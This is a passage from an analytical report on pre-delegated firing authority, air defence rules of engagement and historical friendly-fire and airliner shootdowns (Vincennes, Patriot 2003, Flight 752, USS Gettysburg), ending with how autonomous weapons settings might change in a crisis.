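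Officers can also refuse an order, which a program cannot do unless its designers have anticipated the reason. This helps when the order rests on a mistake, but officers might also refuse a sound order, so governments that fear an attack on their leaders may prefer a program. It is hard to say how often officers would refuse. In the cases above, nobody is known to have received a valid order under pre-delegated authority and declined it.

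Recall is difficult for both human units and autonomous weapons. The American order to the Atlantic commander told him to warn his manned forces that they might be recalled before reaching their targets, but a missile crew can only be recalled before it fires. An officer who has lost his official link may still hear of a ceasefire on an ordinary radio, or notice that the war he expected has not started. Software can accept a cancellation only through channels built for it, and authority was delegated because those channels might fail. However, designers can make the software's authority expire automatically, whereas a person might ignore a deadline out of anger. Iran's experience suggests that human units may not stop promptly.

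The largest difference between officers and machines is probably how many units make the same mistake. Suppose ten isolated units face the same confusing evidence, and each has a 5% chance (another invented figure) of wrongly deciding that it may fire. If ten officers judge independently, the chance that at least one fires is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the chance that all ten do is negligible. If ten machines apply the same rule to the same data, the chance that any of them fires is only 5%, but if one fires, all ten do.

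The average number of mistaken firings is the same in both cases, so which is safer depends on how much harm one firing does. The identical machines are safer if a single nuclear missile would start a war, while the officers are safer if an opponent would overlook one stray shot but not ten at once. For conventional weapons, the officers' scattered errors may often be easier to survive. Oman, for example, responded to the drones at Duqm with a condemnation. Real officers are less independent than the calculation assumes, because they have read the same manual and may hear the same false report.

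Shared software is also quicker to correct. Johnson approved the new Furtherance instructions on 15 October 1968, but the commanders did not receive their briefings until 4 November. A software correction, whether sound or faulty, could reach every connected unit in minutes.

At least in principle, it is easier to identify who should answer for an officer's mistake than for a mistake by software. A court can ask what the officer knew and whether his decision was reasonable. If software fires wrongly, the commander who switched it on can say that it passed its tests, the manufacturer that it met the specification, and the official who approved the specification that nobody foresaw the case. But pre-delegation makes responsibility less clear even when people make all the decisions. In Iran, the president apologised, the foreign minister pointed to instructions given in advance, and a member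 of parliament denied that there had been any mistake. One advantage of software is that it can record which condition it applied and what data it had, so investigators would not need to rely on recollections decades later, as historians of B-59 must.

### What governments have promised

Several governments have said that humans will stay in control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and the United States made a similar commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review that year. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month Congress passed a defence law making it US policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise the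 principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. Russia is not known to have made a comparable public promise.

These are statements of national policy, and none includes a way for other countries to verify it. They are still useful because they make a fully automatic version of Perimeter harder to justify. The promise by the United States, Britain and France is the broadest because it covers the information leaders receive as well as their decision. This matters because a president who has three minutes and a computer's assessment of an attack may be in control only formally.

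The promises do much less to limit pre-delegation. Furtherance would have satisfied most of them even before 1968, because a human general would have given the order to attack both the Soviet Union and China. The promises also apply only to nuclear weapons, so they would not have covered Iran's missile units and do not cover a conventional drone that keeps attacking after it loses contact with its operator.

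## How do weapons control status and rules of engagement change coupling?

Air defence crews always work under permission to fire given in advance, because an aircraft or missile can arrive before headquarters has studied it. Commanders widen or narrow this permission with a short order called the weapons control status, which sets the targets a unit may fire on. The radar, missiles and crew stay the same when the order changes, so any change in coupling comes from the order alone.

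### Hold, tight and free

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-01*, the American manual on countering air and missile threats, defines three statuses:

- Under weapons hold, a unit may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it to.
- Under weapons tight, which is the normal status, it may fire only at targets identified as hostile.
- Under weapons free, it may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

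The Joint Chiefs have since reissued the manual, but the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) still lists weapons control status among the main tools for running an air battle.

The area air defence commander, who runs air defence for a whole theatre, sets the status and can delegate this power to subordinates. Each order covers a particular area and period. The status can also differ by weapon and type of target, so a battery might be "weapons free" for ballistic missiles but "weapons tight" for aircraft.

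The same commander issues air defence warnings. White means that an attack is improbable, yellow that it is probable, and red that it is imminent or under way. Regional commanders may raise the warning for their own area but may not lower it below the theatre's level, so a single officer can put a region on red. Units also have an alert state, which the U.S. Army (2020) defines by the people, equipment and radar emissions needed to be ready to fire.

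The weapons control status determines how much a crew must know before firing, however quickly its readiness allows it to fire. A commander can bring every crew to its station under a red warning and still keep weapons on hold. *JP 3-01* advises that a new warning should not automatically prescribe a specific action, though commanders should consider changing the status and the alert posture. This leaves a buffer, because someone must separately decide to loosen the rules for firing. If planners linked a red warning directly to weapons free to save time, one officer's false alarm would immediately change which aircraft the batteries could shoot down.

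### One aircraft under three orders

Suppose a battery detects an aircraft 40 miles away, approaching at 6 miles a minute. It sends no identification code and does not answer the radio. The battery's missiles can reach 25 miles, and the crew wants to fire before the aircraft comes within 10. It will be in range after two and a half minutes and at the 10-mile line after five. (All these figures are invented.)

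| Status | What must happen before the crew fires | If nobody can identify the aircraft | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Headquarters orders the shot, or the crew has to defend itself | It flies on | Five minutes for headquarters to decide to fire |
| Tight | Someone identifies the aircraft as hostile | It flies on | Five minutes to find evidence that it is hostile |
| Free | The aircraft comes into range with nobody having identified it as friendly | The crew may shoot it down | Two and a half minutes to find evidence that it is friendly |

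Going from weapons tight to weapons free therefore reverses the burden of proof. A dead radio or a slow identification, which protects an aircraft under weapons tight, endangers it under weapons free. After launching a missile, the crew may have one more chance to correct a mistake. An order to "hold fire" requires them to stop missiles already in flight if technically possible, while "cease engagement" lets those missiles continue.

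Weapons free still differs from veto mode because the crew may choose to wait. The difference disappears if the battery is in an automatic mode. American crews can then order "engage hold" to stop the system from attacking a particular target by itself.

Whether weapons free makes sense depends largely on what share of the aircraft in the area is hostile. Suppose 1,000 aircraft approach, of which 10 are hostile. The crews positively identify 95% of the harmless aircraft as friendly and 60% of the attackers as hostile, and never mistake one for the other. Under weapons tight, they fire at six attackers and let four through. Under weapons free, they fire at all ten, but also at about 50 harmless aircraft. If half of the 1,000 were hostile, weapons tight would let 200 attackers through, while under weapons free the crews would fire at 25 harmless aircraft. Closing an area to airliners raises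 the hostile share, which is a strong argument for doing so before declaring the area weapons free.

The definition also leaves a gap for airliners. A foreign airliner is neutral, so identifying it correctly does not make it "friendly", and the rules of engagement have to protect it.

Weapons tight can be almost as permissive as weapons free if the test for "hostile" is loose. The U.S. Army gives these examples of grounds for declaring an aircraft hostile: starting an attack, appearing to be in an attack posture, and failing to send a friendly identification code. If the missing code is enough by itself, the aircraft in the example is a legitimate target under weapons tight too. How tightly coupled the battery is therefore depends on the test for "hostile" as well as the control status.

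A unit that loses all contact with its headquarters keeps its existing rules of engagement and weapons control status, and its commander takes full responsibility for firing. A battery that loses contact while on weapons free may therefore stay on it after the danger has passed, unless the order had an end time.

### Hostile act and hostile intent

Every status, including hold, preserves the right of self-defence, so a commander also has to know what he may defend himself against. American rules of engagement allow a unit to respond to a hostile act, which is an attack or other use of force, or to hostile intent, which is the threat of imminent force. Senior authorities can also declare a whole force hostile. Units may then attack members of that force once they have identified them, without waiting for a hostile act or sign of hostile intent. Supplementary measures add permissions or limits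 for a particular mission.

Rules of engagement also control when a unit may fire, and they can permit fire that its weapons control status would otherwise forbid. A captain under weapons hold may still fire at an approaching aircraft if he believes it is about to attack. If his superiors encourage him to recognise hostile intent sooner, they make the hold less restrictive even though the official status stays the same.

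The rules also determine how many weapons can respond to the same threat. According to the U.S. Air Force, whether self-defence includes defending others depends on the instructions in force. If it does, several ships can fire on an aircraft that appears to threaten one of them.

### From the Stark to the Vincennes

The US Navy's experience in the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq war shows how such rules can change. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles, killing 37 sailors. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation, released by the U.S. Navy (2018), found that the crew had tracked the aircraft continuously. They expected it to pass no closer than 11 nautical miles and organised themselves to collect data for a routine report.

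The fighter turned towards the Stark when it was thirty miles away, and its missiles hit less than five minutes later. The officer in charge of the watch tried to raise readiness in the last few minutes, but the ship never fired. Nobody was at the weapons control position, another operator had left on personal business, and the gun meant to shoot down incoming missiles was on stand-by.

The crew had some reason for its assumption. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* notes that Iraq had flown 330 such missions in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, apparently none of them American warships. Sharp concluded that the existing rules let the Stark warn the aircraft and then fire without waiting to be hit. But the Naval Institute's article states that "authority, however, does not equal expectation". Before the attack, commanders worried mainly about mines and political incidents.

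Those expectations changed quickly. The Navy reprimanded the Stark's captain and weapons officer, and both left the service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. A few days after the attack, Admiral Bernsen said his ships were on heightened alert but the rules of engagement had not changed, according to The Press' *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987).

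Commanders later received revised rules, which Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The rules clarified commanders' authority to act against hostile intent, and their superiors emphasised that they did not have to be shot at before acting. The United States also told aircraft in the Gulf to be ready to identify themselves by radio and warned that failing to answer, or flying threateningly, could put them at risk. Few airlines changed their routes. If Sharp was right about the old rules, the revision changed what the Navy expected of its captains more than what it allowed them to do.

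On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in Iranian waters when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The airport was also a military airfield, and Iranian F-14 fighters had flown from it that week. The airliner headed towards the Vincennes, whose crew labelled it "unidentified assumed hostile". After learning of the aircraft, Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire. It did not answer 12 warnings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Rogers fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

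Both crews had about five minutes. The Stark's crew knew they were watching an Iraqi fighter and assumed it was harmless, while the Vincennes' crew assumed an unknown aircraft was hostile.

### Were the rules to blame?

The crew of the Vincennes made two serious mistakes. First, a sailor detected a military identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s and announced that the aircraft was an F-14, although the airliner was sending only a civilian code. He had to adjust his equipment's range by hand to follow the airliner, so it may have picked up the code from another aircraft near Bandar Abbas. Second, shortly before Rogers fired, a crew member tracking the airliner reported that it was descending when it was climbing.

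Crowe thought neither mistake was decisive. Without the F-14 report, he wrote, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Even if Rogers had known the correct altitude, he would have faced an aircraft low enough to attack within the next nine miles. Crowe added that Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the gunboats "until proved otherwise".

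Crowe meant this as a defence of the captain, but it is also the best evidence that the rules contributed to the disaster. If he was right, a crew that made no mistakes would probably have fired too. The label and the duty to act early had much the same effect on this one aircraft as declaring weapons free, which nobody had done. They also coupled a fight with small boats to civilian air traffic, because the gunfire made a passing airliner look like part of the attack.

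There are reasons to be cautious about Crowe's argument. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the investigation contradicted his earlier public claims that the airliner was diving and outside its usual air corridor. The frigate USS Sides, under Rogers' tactical command, also identified the aircraft as non-hostile seconds before he fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. The Sides presumably had the same rules, so the rules did not force anyone to shoot. But the comparison is imperfect because the airliner was heading towards the Vincennes, and the Sides does not seem to have been fighting the gunboats.

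The displays probably mattered less. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar data and helps direct weapons, recorded the flight accurately. Crowe recommended showing on the main screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which might have exposed the false report of a descent. But the crew first made that report only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, when he was already close to deciding.

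The ship's position may have mattered more than the displays. Aegis can detect aircraft at long range, but this gave Rogers little extra time because the ship was so close to an airfield. The airliner was approaching at five to six miles a minute, so another 30 miles would have given him five or six more minutes. Pursuing the gunboats had removed that buffer before the airliner took off.

The rules therefore explain fairly well why an unidentified aircraft was in so much danger. They explain less well why Rogers fired when those aboard the Sides had just reached the opposite conclusion. His crew's mistakes and the gunfight probably contributed a great deal to that decision.

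The Pentagon cleared Rogers and his crew, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had an administrative censure in the case withdrawn. A captain who compared this with the treatment of the Stark's officers might have concluded that firing was safer for his career.

### Putting the rules into software

A human crew can use its training to fill gaps in an order. Before the same order could govern an autonomous weapon, someone would have to write down at least:

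- who may change the status, who may delegate that power, and how the weapon can tell that a message is genuine;
- which area, weapons and targets the order covers, when it ends, and which status then applies;
- what evidence makes a target friendly, neutral or hostile, how recent it must be, and what to do when two pieces of evidence conflict;
- what the weapon does if it cannot identify a target or loses contact with its commander;
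- whether it may defend other units, and which ones;
- what happens to an attack already under way when the status becomes stricter.

Even delivering the order to an autonomous weapon would require changes. American forces generally announce the status by voice or text chat rather than over the data links that connect their weapons. Sending it directly over a data link would be faster, but would remove the person who now hears the order and can question it.

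Some of these terms, such as areas, times, altitudes and identification codes, are easy to program because they are already numbers. Ballistic missiles also follow a distinctive path, so the U.S. Army recommends basing the rules for them on trajectory. "Attack posture", "threatening manner" and "hostile intent" are much harder because they describe what someone is about to do, and a program can only check for signs that tend to go with an attack.

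Suppose a program used Crowe's reasons for defending Rogers as its rule for firing. During a battle, it would be allowed to fire at any aircraft that had taken off from a military airfield, was approaching the ship, gave off no identifiable radar signal and ignored warnings. Flight 655 met all these conditions, so the program would have shot it down even if all its data had been correct.

An exception for aircraft that send a civilian code would have saved the airliner, but Crowe pointed out that an attacker could send the same code as camouflage. Another rule would be to fire only at approaching aircraft using a fighter's radar. The Stark had detected emissions from the Mirage, while the Vincennes detected no radar signals from the airliner, so this rule might have led both ships to the right decision. But ships following it might also have fired on Iraqi fighters that meant to fly past,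 and a pilot who knew the rule could approach with his radar off.

Commanders could instead let the weapon respond only to hostile acts and leave judgements about intent to a person. A crewed ship that takes the first hit can lose many of its crew, as the Stark did. If an uncrewed weapon waits for the first shot, the weapon may be the only loss, so this restriction is much easier to accept when the weapon is not protecting anyone.

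## What have air defences on wartime readiness done by mistake?

Since 2003, air defence crews on wartime readiness have shot down several aircraft that posed no threat, and official investigators have examined these shootdowns. They are the closest real cases to an autonomous force on alert. Machines did much of the detecting and tracking, and crews had about a minute or less to decide in the two cases with a published decision time. But a person decided to fire in the three best-documented cases, so they are direct evidence about alert postures but only indirect evidence about weapons that fire by themselves.

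### Patriot batteries in the Iraq war

Patriot is an American air defence system that combines a radar, computers and interceptor missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

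Late on 22 March 2003, a battery used this permission against a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet, and his flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on the crew's radar showed such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic request for identification, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry, says the crew had about one minute to decide and followed their rules of engagement.

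The board found that several buffers were missing:

- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture.
- Nobody had loaded the battery's codes for Mode 1, a simple unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
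- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when the board thought they should have covered only what Iraq was known to have.
- The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were or how far they could shoot.

The crew's request for identification was a weaker check than it seemed, because the computer already treated the lack of a reply as a sign of a missile. A single fault in the Tornado therefore helped cause the computer to mislabel it as a missile, and then appeared to confirm that label. The Mode 1 codes might have given the crew a second chance to identify the aircraft, as the board believed, but if the power had failed, the Tornado may not have been able to reply in any mode.

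A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats and taught them little about recognising a false alarm.

The two governments stressed different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)* reports that US Central Command attributed the mistake to the failure of the aircraft's transponder. The British board named eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The board's longer list is more useful, because aircraft equipment will sometimes fail and a safe system has to allow for that.

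In early April a Patriot battery classified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the Patriot's radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Defense Science Board adds that the Patriot was thought to be an enemy battery. This is tight coupling in practice, because a mistake by one part of the coalition's network set off self-defence by another part within the same engagement.

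The board identified three general weaknesses. The encrypted identification system, Mode 4, "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Data did not flow reliably between Patriot, warships and radar aircraft, so a battery could be "very much alone". Crews also operated Patriot in a largely automatic way, which suited a heavy missile attack but not this war, which involved nine enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights.

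A very accurate system could still do badly because there were so many flights and so few missiles. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. But two of the eleven targets (18%) that the board's summary describes Patriots firing at were friendly. If Iraq had launched 900 missiles instead of nine and the batteries had made the same two mistakes, the figure would have been about 0.2%.

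Testing might not have revealed the problem either. The board estimated that Patriot radars had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If they had two million, two shootdowns amount to one error per million observations. A system with that error rate has about a 90% chance of completing 100,000 independent trials without a mistake.

### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, at around 2 a.m., Iran fired about 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Expecting the United States to strike back, Iran put its air defences on their highest level of alert, but Tehran's main international airport stayed open.

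Shortly after 6 a.m., an operator from Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just taken off. All 176 people on board died. Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting it.

The operator was in charge of a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radar and short-range missiles. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), an interim report, describes a chain of four errors. After the unit changed position, its crew failed to realign the system with north, so every target appeared 107 degrees away from its true direction (Iran's final report gives 105). The airliner was southeast of the unit and flying northwest, but the operator's display showed it to the west-southwest, flying northeast towards Tehran. His message to the Coordination Center, the headquarters responsible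 for identifying targets, then did not get through. He decided by himself that the aircraft was a threat, and finally he fired without permission.

The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), the work of a forensic team of Canadian officials, sets out the timing from Iran's reports:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects the airliner |
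| 06:14:19 | He tries to report it to the Coordination Center |
| 06:14:39 | Having had no answer, he fires the first missile |
| 06:15:09 | He fires a second missile |

He therefore fired 43 seconds after detecting the aircraft and 20 seconds after calling for help. A Revolutionary Guards general, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said the operator had only 10 seconds to decide. The times in Iran's interim report may be off by three seconds, which is far too little to explain the difference, but Hajizadeh may have been counting from a later moment.

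Iranian procedures did not allow an operator to fire if he could not reach the Coordination Center. The Canadian team thought the alert had probably passed authority to fire down to a lower level than usual, though very probably not as far as the operator. The unit was therefore formally in approval mode. But the operator could launch without approval, so the requirement must have been only a rule, with no lock on the weapon to enforce it. Software that enforced the rule would have held fire, which is a point in favour of automation.

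Whether the misalignment was bad luck or negligence depends on when the radar was operating, which is disputed. Iran says that moving the unit 100 metres at 04:54 introduced the error, and that the unit then stayed on standby until 06:07. If so, Flight 752 was the first departure from the airport that the operator could have tracked after the move, and no earlier flight could have exposed the error. The Canadian team doubted that a unit on the highest alert would have stayed on standby. It thought the radar had probably been operating all along, in which case four airliners had already taken off since the move and appeared in the wrong place without anyone correcting the error.

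The Canadian version is more plausible, but it also shows that the alert and the misalignment were not enough to cause a shootdown, because four airliners got through. The team inferred that the operator had very likely checked earlier flights with his command, so one possible difference is that his call failed this time, though the team could not confirm that he made one. Iranian officials suggested that the network might have been overloaded. The Canadians thought this was consistent with what they knew, and they found no evidence of jamming.

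Neither investigation was fully independent. Iran's civil investigators treated most of what the military did as outside their scope. The Canadian team had no access to the crash site or the witnesses, relied partly on classified intelligence that outsiders cannot check, and worked for a government that was seeking reparations. The two investigations agree about the misalignment and the mistaken identity, and differ mainly on how much to blame the operator's superiors.

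Iran had also considered the risk to airliners in advance. Its final report, quoted in AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure*, mentions "the threats caused by the alertness of defense forces". The military cleared airliners from routes near the Iraqi border because there would be no time to move them once fighting started. Around Tehran, where it rated the risk as low, it required only that the air defence sector approve each departure. Flight 752 had this approval. Military controllers had its flight plan and, according to Iran, were receiving its radar data, but nothing suggests that any of this information reached the missile operator.

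### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen. Around midnight GMT on 21 December, the cruiser fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the cruiser mistook a returning jet for an incoming missile. One missile destroyed an F/A-18, but its crew survived. The crew of a second jet felt the other missile go by and watched it hit the sea, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

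The ships had been in the Red Sea for only seven days. A few hours earlier, the carrier had launched its first attack on Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. Like the crews in Iran, the sailors were expecting a cruise missile when a friendly aircraft appeared, but they had just been attacked and the Iranian crews had not.

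The Navy's investigators still found that the captain's decision to fire was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given what he knew at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing factors: the cruiser had too few chances to train with the rest of the group, the group lacked cohesion, and the cruiser's crew lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for sailors speaking up when they think a superior is making a mistake.

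Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also reports a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire, but commanders saw the mistake coming too late to use it. Such a warning is a buffer only if someone can recognise the danger and send the message before the missile hits.

### How much was the posture to blame?

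| Aircraft | Posture | Missing check | Time available | Official view of the decision to fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Tornado, 2003 | Invasion under way, with self-defence allowed | Working identification and a direct link to headquarters | About one minute | Within the rules |
| US F/A-18, 2003 | The same war, with crews watching for ballistic missiles | Reliable identification and a shared air picture | No public figure from the Defense Science Board | No public judgement on the crew from the board |
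| Flight 752, 2020 | Highest alert, with a counterstrike expected | Correct alignment and approval from headquarters | 43 seconds from detection to launch | Against the rules, according to Iran |
| US F/A-18, 2024 | Combat, hours after a Houthi attack | Challenge from the captain's own crew and coordination with the carrier | No figure in the Navy's summary | Neither reasonable nor prudent |

The crews' wartime readiness mattered in every case because they had live missiles and expected an attack, but it did not necessarily cause the original faults. The best evidence is the Defense Science Board's remark that Mode 4 had often failed in training exercises. The fault existed in peacetime and had gone unrepaired for years. The same kind of failed identification that causes only embarrassment in an exercise killed two men in March 2003.

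The training problems also predated the fighting. The Patriot crews had learned to trust their computer before they went to the Gulf, and the Gettysburg had practised too little with its carrier before anyone attacked it. In the same December 2025 release, the Navy said that a high operational tempo had contributed to the loss of another of the Truman's jets, when an arresting wire failed in May 2025, but it did not list tempo among the causes of the Gettysburg shootdown. The Navy has some interest in blaming problems it can correct without changing its deployments, but its account still suggests that a better-prepared ship could have coped with the same posture.

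Automation had a clear role in only one of the three well-documented cases. The Patriot computer misidentified the Tornado, and the crew believed it. In Iran, the operator classified the airliner himself, using a display that was wrong because people had set it up badly. The Gettysburg's captain also made his own decision. Taking the computer out of the decision would therefore not remove the danger, although overly broad criteria in a computer can cause the same mistake at every battery that uses them.

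In two of the cases, however, preparing for war seems to have created faults as well as making them lethal. The Patriot battery was operating before its communications equipment had arrived. By Iran's account, the Iranian crew misaligned their system when they moved it for tactical reasons. Military networks are also most likely to be overloaded during an alert. These cases are better evidence than the incidents of 1962 that a higher state of readiness can make mistakes more frequent. A comparison, such as with how often Iranian crews misalign their systems in routine training, would strengthen that evidence, but no such figures are public.

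The posture also affected how people interpreted what they saw. Hajizadeh said that the air defence network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times that night and told all units to be vigilant. No American attack came, so these reports were false. An operator who had heard them would have found it easy to believe that an object apparently flying towards Tehran from the direction of Iraq was one of those missiles. The operator still had evidence against this, because a misaligned compass doesn't change an aircraft's speed or make a climbing airliner appear to descend.

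### What slower rules would have cost

The readiness that led to these deaths also protected people. In 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and called the overall performance "a substantial success". None of the missiles caused damage or casualties.

Victoria Samson, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, was less impressed. *Patriots Hold Your Applause (2003)* reports her objections that none of the nine ballistic missiles was a Scud, which Patriot had struggled against in 1991, and that Patriot could not handle Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The board agreed that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow, but replied that their short range and the fear of chemical warheads still made them fairly difficult targets.

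Even so, a rule that let one more missile through could easily have caused more deaths than it prevented. The two Patriot shootdowns killed three people. In 1991, a clock fault made a Patriot battery miss a single Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks.

Commanders could have set different firing speeds for different targets. The Tornado was shot down under the rules for anti-radiation missiles, and neither the British summary nor the American one mentions an Iraqi attack on a battery with such missiles. Making crews wait a little longer before firing at an apparent anti-radiation missile, or narrowing the computer's criteria to weapons Iraq might have, would probably have added little risk. Neither change would have saved the F/A-18, which the system misidentified as a ballistic missile. Delaying fire at apparent ballistic missiles would have been much riskier.

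The Gettysburg case is harder to judge. The threat was real, and in April 2025 the Truman lost another F/A-18, which fell overboard while the carrier was turning to avoid a ballistic missile. A cruiser that waited for certainty about every contact might eventually have let a missile reach a carrier with thousands of people on board. But the Navy knew its own jets were coming back that night and where they were supposed to land, so better coordination could have protected them without making the ship slower to fire at anything else.

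For Flight 752, closing the airport for a few hours would have been an even easier remedy. Iran planned to stop all commercial flights once an attack began. That would have been too late for any airliner already in the air, and it left airliners exposed to Iran's own defences before any attack came. With the airspace closed, the operator could have fired just as quickly at a real cruise missile, and his mistakes would have been much less likely to kill civilians.

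The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control over the system. That makes sense for a war with few missiles and thousands of friendly aircraft, but the operator near Tehran had plenty of control and very little information. Those who fired at the Tornado and at Flight 752 lacked information that another unit probably could have given them. Better links would help, though they also spread mistakes. If Hajizadeh's account is accurate, the operator near Tehran had already received several false reports of cruise missiles over the same network that failed to carry his question.

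## What would change when an autonomous force moves from peacetime to crisis settings?

In the best-documented shootdowns, a person decided to fire, and the alert mainly shaped what that person expected to see. In an autonomous force, much of the alert would consist of new settings, which one order could apply to hundreds of weapons at once. Some of these settings already exist in air defence systems and drones, and American policy puts conditions on others, but the shift as a whole is a projection.

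### Eight settings

| Setting | Likely change in a crisis | Buffer removed | Fault that could spread | Known or projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weapons | Reserves come out of storage | Small scale | A flaw common to the fleet shows up in many places at once | Projected |
| Area and duration | Wider zones, longer missions | Distance and an early end | Weapons attack in places nobody has checked recently | Limits exist, but a crisis change is projected |
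| Target classes | From missiles and aircraft to vehicles or people | A narrow description that few harmless objects fit | One wrong description applies to a whole class | Defence against missiles exists, wider use is mostly projected |
| Confidence needed | A lower score is enough | Time for a second look | Weak identifications become attacks | Projected |
| Approval or veto | From approval to veto | The pause when nobody answers | An operator's backlog becomes a series of attacks | Some air defences have both modes |
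| Lost communications | From stopping to carrying on | The chance to call off the attack | An outdated order stays in force | Partly observed in Ukraine |
| Shared target data | One unit's report is enough for others to fire | Separate observation | One false track reaches many weapons | Networked defence exists, large swarms are projected |
| Software updates | Hours instead of weeks or months | Testing | A bad update reaches every weapon | Projected for a crisis |

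### More weapons, for longer

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted the first American directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a faulty system can do before a person corrects it. This depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes. In approval mode the operator can catch a mistake before the next attack, but in veto mode he must first notice that something is wrong and work out what to do. If nobody can intervene, the weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

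Scharre's main worry is that other weapons of the same type would have the same flaw. In an invented example, a faulty weapon attacks once every two minutes, and its operators need ten minutes to notice and switch it off. One weapon would make five mistaken attacks, a peacetime patrol of four would make 20, and a crisis deployment of 200 would make 1,000, even though each weapon is as reliable as before.

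That is close to a worst case, because it assumes that all 200 weapons meet the conditions that trigger the flaw. A hacked update might trigger it in all of them, but an unusual pattern of light on one hillside would not affect the whole force. Two hundred weapons going wrong together would also be easier to notice than four. Scharre wrote at the time that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", and he based his warning on the general behaviour of complex systems, including Perrow's theory. The nearest observed case is the Patriot computer's overly broad criteria in 2003, which could have misled any battery that used them.

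Commanders are likely to have more weapons to call on. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt, an office to prepare a new American command for autonomous warfare. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Army then ordered faster work on several autonomous systems, including "autonomous fires", to get them to units by fiscal year 2028. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a November memo that says the new command should reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027.

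American policy already limits the area and duration of autonomous attacks. The Department of Defense directive of 2023 requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", or else stop or ask for more input. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, notes that the area limit was new and that the Pentagon therefore cannot field weapons without limits on both time and area. But the directive doesn't specify a number of hours or square miles, so a commander whose intentions widen in a crisis can widen the zone and still comply.

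A longer mission also leaves more time for conditions to change. If staff confirm at dawn that a road carries only military traffic, a weapon on a thirty-minute mission will probably finish before the traffic changes, but one on a twelve-hour mission may encounter families leaving a city because of the crisis.

### What counts as a target

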